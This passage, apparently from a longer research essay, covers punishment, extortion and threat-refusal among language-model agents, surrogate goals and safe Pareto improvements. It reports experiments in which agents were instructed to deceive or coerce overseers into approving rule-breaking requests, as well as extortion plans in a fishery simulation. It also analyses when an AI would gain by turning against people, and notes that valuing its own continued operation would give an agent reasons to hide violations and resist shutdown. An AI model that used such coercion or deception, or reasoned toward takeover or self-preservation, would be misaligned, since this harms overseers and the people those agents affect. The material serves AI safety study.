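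Part of the reason is that at three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment. This looks like the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities, but revenge doesn't explain it. Models that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round, and two of the three sizes targeted high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

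The largest model did direct its punishment at low contributors, who received 0.25 more punishment for every token they withheld. If this figure counts punishment points, each of which removes three tokens, a player lost 0.75 tokens to punishment for each token it withheld and gained only 0.6. The model should then have contributed more, but its contributions fell from 8.0 to 7.5 tokens. Teo suggests that such models settle on a way of playing when they recognise the type of game and don't revise it in later rounds. Even well-aimed punishment would not change the behaviour of agents like these.

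Teo's paper is a working draft by a single author, and Qwen 2.5 is an old family of small models. His program recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a punishment decision, so the models may have punished more than he recorded. Who received punishment changed with the wording of the instructions and the size of the model.

Newer tests give conflicting results. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Contributions also collapsed most in the models that punished most. This supports Teo's result with a wider range of models, although a correlation can't show whether punishment caused the collapse or resulted from it.

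*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the opposite for a model trained on rewards that depend on how the whole group performs. Without punishment, the model's average contribution reached 81 per cent of its tokens during training and then fell to 31 per cent. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a group that punished at the start and then sustained higher contributions without punishing again. Successful deterrence should look like this, but one case can't show how often it happens.

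The most relevant result for a value-maximising agent comes from *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which simulated a ten-round game in which four players could punish one another. When the models were instructed to maximise their final earnings, contributions stayed near zero, as theory predicts for a game of known length. This was a preliminary run to choose the settings, not a full experiment, but it suggests that peer punishment depends on agents having some motive besides their own earnings, as it does in people.

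### Punishment that destroys what it protects

Agents that share a resource can also punish by overusing it. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) placed one uncooperative agent among three others in a simulated fishery and gave it a detailed plan to follow. A language model wrote several plans, checked and scored them, and revised the best one after every turn.

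One of the punishment plans sets a limit of 8 units of fish. The punishing agent stays within the limit and warns the others that if anybody exceeds it, it will take 40 units in every later turn. In the sample plan, another agent takes 15 units in the seventh turn, and the punishing agent then takes 40 in each turn until the end.

This plan has three faults as a deterrent. When all four agents cooperated, the best models averaged 10 units each per turn and the stock lasted all 12 turns, so an agent taking this sustainable share would break the limit of 8. The punishment of 40 units equals the whole group's sustainable catch, so it hurts the two agents that obeyed as much as the one that didn't. The punishment is also permanent, so once it begins, p and q are equal and no agent has a reason to hold back.

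Punishment was still the least destructive of the six kinds of uncooperative behaviour that Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared, because the punishing agent did no harm until another agent exceeded its limit. An agent that extorted a larger share did much more damage. It took 25 units every turn and threatened to empty the lake if any of the others objected. To keep the total catch at 40, the other three would have had to halve their shares to 5 each. A combined measure of how long the stock lasted, how much the agents caught and how equally they shared it fell from 100 to about 20 per cent.

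These agents were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that language models would make such threats on their own. Once one agent made such a threat, the others offered little protection.

### Whether an AI agent has anything to lose

The law usually uses incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control people who act for others. Kolt (2025, *Governing AI Agents*) argues that these tools might not work on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that nobody can interpret.

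A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent values what the penalty takes away. Ye and Steinhardt's agents had a reason to avoid removal because their instructions told them to win votes, matches or fish. The reward was only a number in their prompt, and an agent with other instructions might have lost nothing it valued by being removed.

Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. A fine matters to this agent because it reduces the profit, but a platform that can reach only the agent's account can take no more than the account holds. If the agent could earn an extra $60,000 by misleading customers and the account holds $100,000, then to deter it the platform would have to make punishment at least 60 percentage points more likely for a dishonest agent than for an honest one. The law could hold the user liable for more. That would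 give the user a reason to choose and instruct the agent carefully, but it would affect the agent's choices only if the agent took the user's losses into account.

Removal is an even weaker penalty for an agent that can return under another name. Under EscRepVote, a newcomer starts with a reliability of 2/3, while an agent with one rejected report and no accurate ones has 1/3. The agent with the rejected report would do better to register again under a new name, unless the platform makes new accounts expensive or limits what they can do.

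A designer could give the agent more to lose, for instance by requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if the platform removes it. This makes deserved punishment more effective but also makes false reports more harmful. If a compliant agent has a one-in-five chance of removal, a $1,000 deposit costs it $200 on average.

Training an agent to value its own continued operation would be much riskier. It would give every platform something to threaten, but it would also give the agent a reason to conceal its violations, tamper with the platform's evidence and get rid of other agents that might report it. The agent would have the same reason to resist its owner, who may need to switch it off to correct a fault. Anyone else able to shut it down could use that power to extort something from it.

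## Refusing threats and redirecting them

An extorter gains from threatening to shut an agent down only if the agent sometimes gives in. A target could therefore adopt a policy of never giving in to threats and make sure everybody knows about it.

As in the first worked case, suppose that the target gains 3 by acting and loses 10 if punished. The punisher always sees what the target did and can commit itself to carrying out its threat. It gains 4 if the target refrains and loses 1 by punishing.

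| | Target | Punisher |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, and the target acts | 3 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target refrains | 0 | 4 |
| Threat, and the target acts and suffers the punishment | −7 | −1 |

A target that judges each threat separately refrains, since 0 is better than −7. The punisher foresees this, makes the threat and gains 4. But if the punisher knows that the target will act regardless, it would gain nothing from a threat and lose 1, so it makes none and the target keeps its 3. Acting regardless of threats is a commitment, like the punisher's. It would hurt the target if the punisher did make a threat, but it can remove the punisher's reason to make one.

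### Where refusal fails

For a policy of refusing threats to work, the punisher has to be able to recognise it. If the punisher can't tell refusers from other targets, and a share s of all targets give in, a threat is worth 4 × s − 1 × (1 − s) on average, which is positive if s is above one fifth. If a quarter of the targets give in, the punisher threatens them all, and each refuser ends up with −7. In this case, refusers are safe only if most other targets refuse too. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the strongest effect of giving in is that it encourages other people to extort the same target.

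Refusal also fails against a punisher that has committed itself first, because the target can then only choose between 0 and −7. A commenter on Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that both sides face the same problem. Each wants to stick to its policy, refusing or threatening, regardless of what the other does, so that the other adapts to it. If both succeed, the target gets −7 and the punisher gets −1, the worst outcome for each.

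Mikhail Samin argues that a target needn't care who committed first. If the target ignores the order of commitments, punishers that can predict its behaviour have no reason to rush to commit. This is convincing for punishers that make such predictions, but it doesn't help against one that has already bound itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how this could happen by accident if two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late.

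Finally, a punisher may want to do the harm anyway. If punishing brought it a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 1, threatening a refuser would be worth more than staying silent. Anger can make punishing worthwhile, as in the experiments by Dufwenberg and colleagues, and so can concern for reputation, as with the chain store. However, *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that punishing usually harms the punisher's reputation, though this is a guess.

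### Threats and ordinary enforcement

Someone who refused every demand backed by a possible harm would refuse to pay their mortgage and soon lose their home. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments does so to recover its money, and would want to even if it had never warned the borrower. Another commenter on Samin's post therefore proposes that a statement is a threat only if carrying it out leaves the speaker worse off than if they had never made it. This is close to Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings.

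Samin accepts the test with one addition: an agent that changes itself to want to do the harm, in order to influence others, is still making a threat. Without this addition, a punisher could get around any refusal policy by building a machine that likes punishing. It could also send a subordinate who has no authority to negotiate, as companies do when they use customer service staff who can't approve refunds. Samin's target would swerve to avoid a boulder that rolled by itself, but not one that somebody had pushed to make it swerve. To follow this policy, the target would need to know whether the boulder was pushed, which a punisher has strong reason to hide.

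The test gives awkward results for criminal law. Prison is expensive, and a state that jails a thief to discourage others often gains little from jailing that particular thief. Samin accepts that punishment which exists only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents, though he thinks it makes sense to lock people up to stop them from committing more crimes. A commenter objects that the state still has reason to follow through, because other people are watching. If preventing crime benefits the population, a smarter population should be at least as good at making punishment work.

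As the objection says, what a punisher loses by carrying out a single punishment can't determine whether its threat should be refused. Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse robots lose something whenever they punish, yet the rule they enforce benefits every robot that obeys it. Extortion leaves its target worse off than if the extortionist had never appeared, whereas a good rule leaves most of the agents subject to it better off than they would be without a rule. Samin also relies on fairness in the end, since he calls taxes "somewhat threat-shaped" but doubts that they are unfair. Agents that disagree about what is fair will therefore disagree about which demands they should refuse.

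### Giving in just rarely enough

A target that always refuses suffers the full harm whenever its policy fails to prevent a threat. Samin recommends a milder policy, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this policy, the target sometimes gives in, but with a probability too low to make the threat profitable.

Let F be what the other side gets if it behaves fairly, D what it gets if it makes its demand and the target gives in, and R what it gets if the target refuses. If the target gives in with probability s, the demand is unprofitable when:

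s × D + (1 − s) × R < F

Solving for s gives:

s < (F − R) / (D − R)

Samin's main example is the ultimatum game with $10, where the fair offer is $5. If the proposer offers $4, he keeps $6 when the target accepts and gets nothing when it refuses. The target should accept with a probability just below 5/6, so that the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 he would keep after a fair offer. Samin's second example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The last row uses the payoffs from the worked case above.

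| | F | D | R | Highest chance of giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, offer of $4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 83% |
| Ultimatum game, offer of $1 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 56% |
| Chicken, and the other driver won't swerve | 2 | 5 | −100 | 97% |
| Worked case | 0 | 4 | −1 | 20% |

In Chicken, the milder policy is a great improvement, because the target crashes in 3 per cent of cases instead of always. It achieves much less in the worked case, where the target can give in only a fifth of the time, so its average payoff when threatened is −5.6 instead of −7. If punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by only 0.1, the target could give in only 2.4 per cent of the time. The policy therefore helps most against threats that would be disastrous for both sides, and hardly at all against threats that the punisher loses little by carrying out.

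The target also needs to know the other side's payoffs. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about them to refuse, which brings back all the risks of strict refusal. The rule also causes trouble when bargaining lasts several rounds. Suppose a player offers $1, which the target accepts with a probability of about 5/9, and makes a fair offer of $5 if the target refuses. He then gets 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 5 = $7.22 on average. Samin suggests that the target should refuse all early offers and apply the rule only to the last one. But a new offer may reflect new information, and the target can't always tell this from a bargaining trick.

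Deals can also fail when neither player is trying to exploit the other. If one sincerely believes that he deserves $6 and the other believes that an equal split is fair, one deal in six fails.

### Threats against something harmless

Refusal is meant to prevent threats, while a surrogate goal makes them harmless if somebody carries them out. An agent adopts this extra goal so that others will direct their threats at it instead of at what the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the name in a blog post in 2017.

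*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent run his business. His competitor Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work and costs her the same, but if the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob loses nothing.

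With the payoffs of the worked case, suppose that the target gives in half the time. The punisher expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 whether the threat is real or aimed at the surrogate goal. The target expects 0.5 × (−7) = −3.5 from a real threat and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from one aimed at the surrogate goal. The surrogate goal therefore raises the target's expected payoff by 5, but the target would still get 3 if nobody threatened it.

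Alice must believe that the agent will react to the burning of money as it would to the advertisements. Otherwise, she will threaten the real harm. Even if she believes it, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both work equally well. To give her one, Bob could make the agent slightly more responsive to the harmless threat, or slightly less likely to give in to the real one. The second option is risky if Alice never notices the surrogate goal, because the agent will then refuse real threats more often than Bob wants.

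She must also believe that the surrogate goal hasn't made the agent a tougher bargainer. Bob may be tempted to have his agent demand more once conflict no longer hurts him, and the Center on Long-Term Risk expects other agents to cooperate only if they can rule this out. The Center suggests that the agent adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the surrogate goal when it sets its demands has something to lose if bargaining fails.

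The two threats must be equally bad for the punisher, once legal risk is counted. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' scenarios, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an advertisement, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn its own money. Spreading false rumours could land the company in court, but burning its money probably wouldn't. If the restaurant's agent treated both threats alike, the company could make the safer one more freely, and the owner might face more threats than before. The idea also fails against a punisher that benefits from the harm itself, such as a competitor whose hostile advertisements win over customers.

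### Improvements that need no prediction

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalise the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if one can be certain of this without predicting how the agents would otherwise have played.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can send an army to claim the desert, or give up the desert and use the army only for defence. If both claim it, there is a war. The countries agree to tell their commissions not to send armies. The commissions may still claim the desert by sending only the country's leader, but they must treat competing claims as if the result were war.

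| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions, but a clash no longer causes a war. If each would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know this probability, because the new arrangement is at least as good for both in every case. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed rival.

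The argument assumes that the commissions ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because the commissions know that two claims will no longer lead to war. They need another reason to keep fearing a clash, such as a contract that cuts their pay if one happens.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by changing the real payoffs. In a version of Chicken, both players get −9 if they crash and 3 if they both swerve. Before playing, they agree that if neither swerves, a lottery will decide between a crash and both swerving, with a 5/12 chance of a crash. This makes the outcome worth −2 to each. If only one swerves, one player pays the other, and a similar change applies if both swerve.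 Together, these changes move every payoff halfway towards 5, so the game keeps its structure, and neither player has to care about anything new. In experiments with randomly generated games, allowing payments between the players made such improvements much more common.

Agents can also apply the improvement after bargaining has failed. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that submit computer programs able to read one another. If the programs would otherwise reach an outcome that is bad for both, they replace it with a better one. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents that agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. To agree to this, the agents may have to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, which is much harder than reading a promise.

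### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give a language model a surrogate goal, using the burning of money as the harmless threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with a real threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They compared these methods:

- Simple prompting: the instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
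- Fine-tuning: further training on examples teaches the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- Three steps: the model first checks whether somebody is threatening to burn money. If so, a second prompt has it rewrite the scenario with the corresponding real threat. A third prompt, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, asks how to respond to the rewritten version. In one variant, extra training improved the rewriting step.

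The last step keeps the model from knowing that the threat is harmless, since this knowledge might make it less willing to give in.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers per scenario and measured how far the model's chance of giving in to the harmless threat under each method differed from the original model's chance of giving in to the real one. They averaged the squared differences, correcting for chance variation between samples. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was a close second, and simple prompting was far behind. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to real threats almost unchanged.

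The three-step method had smaller side effects than fine-tuning or simple prompting. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, it changed the model's behaviour by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 per cent, and simple prompting by just over 5 per cent if the model reasoned before answering and more than 10 per cent if it didn't. Simple prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mainly because it refused to answer more questions, but GPT-4's scores didn't get worse.

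These results come from old models. Fine-tuning was possible only on GPT-3.5. That model also refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios. In early trials, even strong models gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the experimenters had to tell them to ignore the pointless ones. Without this instruction, a surrogate goal could have changed little.

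The experiment tested only the target's behaviour. No agent had to choose which threat to make, so it doesn't show that a punisher would notice the surrogate goal, trust it and redirect its threat. Oesterheld and colleagues propose measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would come closer to testing this.

### Coercion between language models

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied what happens when one language model threatens another. In three of their environments, one agent asks an overseer to approve a request that breaks the rules, involving personal data, software with a security flaw, or a research report that departs from its planned method. In a fourth, two agents negotiate a meeting time. The researchers instructed the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without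 that instruction. For coercion, they gave the agent the means to penalise the overseer and to put a named person at risk. They made 100 runs per condition for each combination of models and scenario.

Across the three oversight environments, the instruction to coerce raised approvals by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. Coercion had no effect on approvals of the data requests, but it raised approvals of the flawed software by 13.9 points and of the research report by 8.6. Some of the increase may be due to persistence, because agents with an instruction could keep arguing after a rejection, whereas the other runs ended at the first decision.

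A threat preceded 943 approvals, but it is hard to say how many it caused. In 99.7 per cent of these cases, the overseer either approved in its first reply or had also heard arguments for the request. Overseers mentioned the threats or their consequences in 71 sentences of their approval messages, but never as a reason to approve. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and said in 77 per cent that it had no bearing on their decision. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded the overseers, or may have given them a way to back down without admitting it.

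The models differed greatly in their willingness to threaten. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every oversight run when told to coerce. Across all four environments, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. Sonnet refused the instruction in 95 per cent of its oversight runs. Threatening more often didn't bring more success:

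| | Oversight runs with a threat | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | almost none | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | all | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | all | 12% |

In the meeting negotiations, coercion won the first agent its preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs, but 44.7 per cent ended with no meeting. The no-meeting figure may be too high, because these runs allowed fewer messages.

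The overseers mostly behaved as a refusal policy requires, but their behaviour couldn't discourage the threats because the experimenters had told the other agent to make them. It is also unclear whether the overseers had anything to lose. Kolt raises the same doubt about punishing AI agents in general. Smith and colleagues think a serious oversight system would not give the agent under review so much power over its overseer.

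### Whether people should be the first to threaten AI systems

People could also threaten AI systems to deter them from seizing power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against this on moral and practical grounds. The systems' suffering may matter morally, and people would be threatening beings they had created and might have given no fair way out. He thinks any punishment should at least meet the standards that apply to human offenders, such as being humane and proportionate, even if harsher punishment would deter better.

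His practical argument is that threats commit powerful agents to making things worse for one another, even when this no longer serves any purpose. He thinks such conflicts are basically the worst way the future could go. He concludes that people should avoid being the ones to introduce threats, and should treat AI systems as they themselves would want to be treated by more powerful agents.

The best case for threatening starts from an AI's own calculation. Suppose that an AI gets 10 if it cooperates with people, 100 if it successfully turns against them and X if it tries and fails. It will try if its chance of success is above:

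(10 − X) / (100 − X)

If failure is worth 0 to an agent, a 10 per cent chance of success is enough to tempt it. If people can commit to a punishment that makes failure worth −100, the agent needs a 55 per cent chance. Human societies also use punishment to deter without falling into endless conflict.

Carlsmith's position can answer much of this reply. People could reach the same threshold of 55 per cent without a threat by raising the reward for cooperating from 10 to 55. An AI with a policy of refusing threats would have no reason to turn this down, because it is a trade. People would have to give up more, since they must reward every AI that cooperates, but an innocent AI would not lose 100 if people wrongly concluded that it had rebelled.

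People can also tell an AI that they will stop it if it turns against them. They would want to stop it even if the warning had no deterrent effect, so the warning isn't a threat under the test of whether carrying it out would leave them worse off. Carlsmith's argument applies most strongly to the extra harm that would push X below zero, which people would inflict only because they had promised to.
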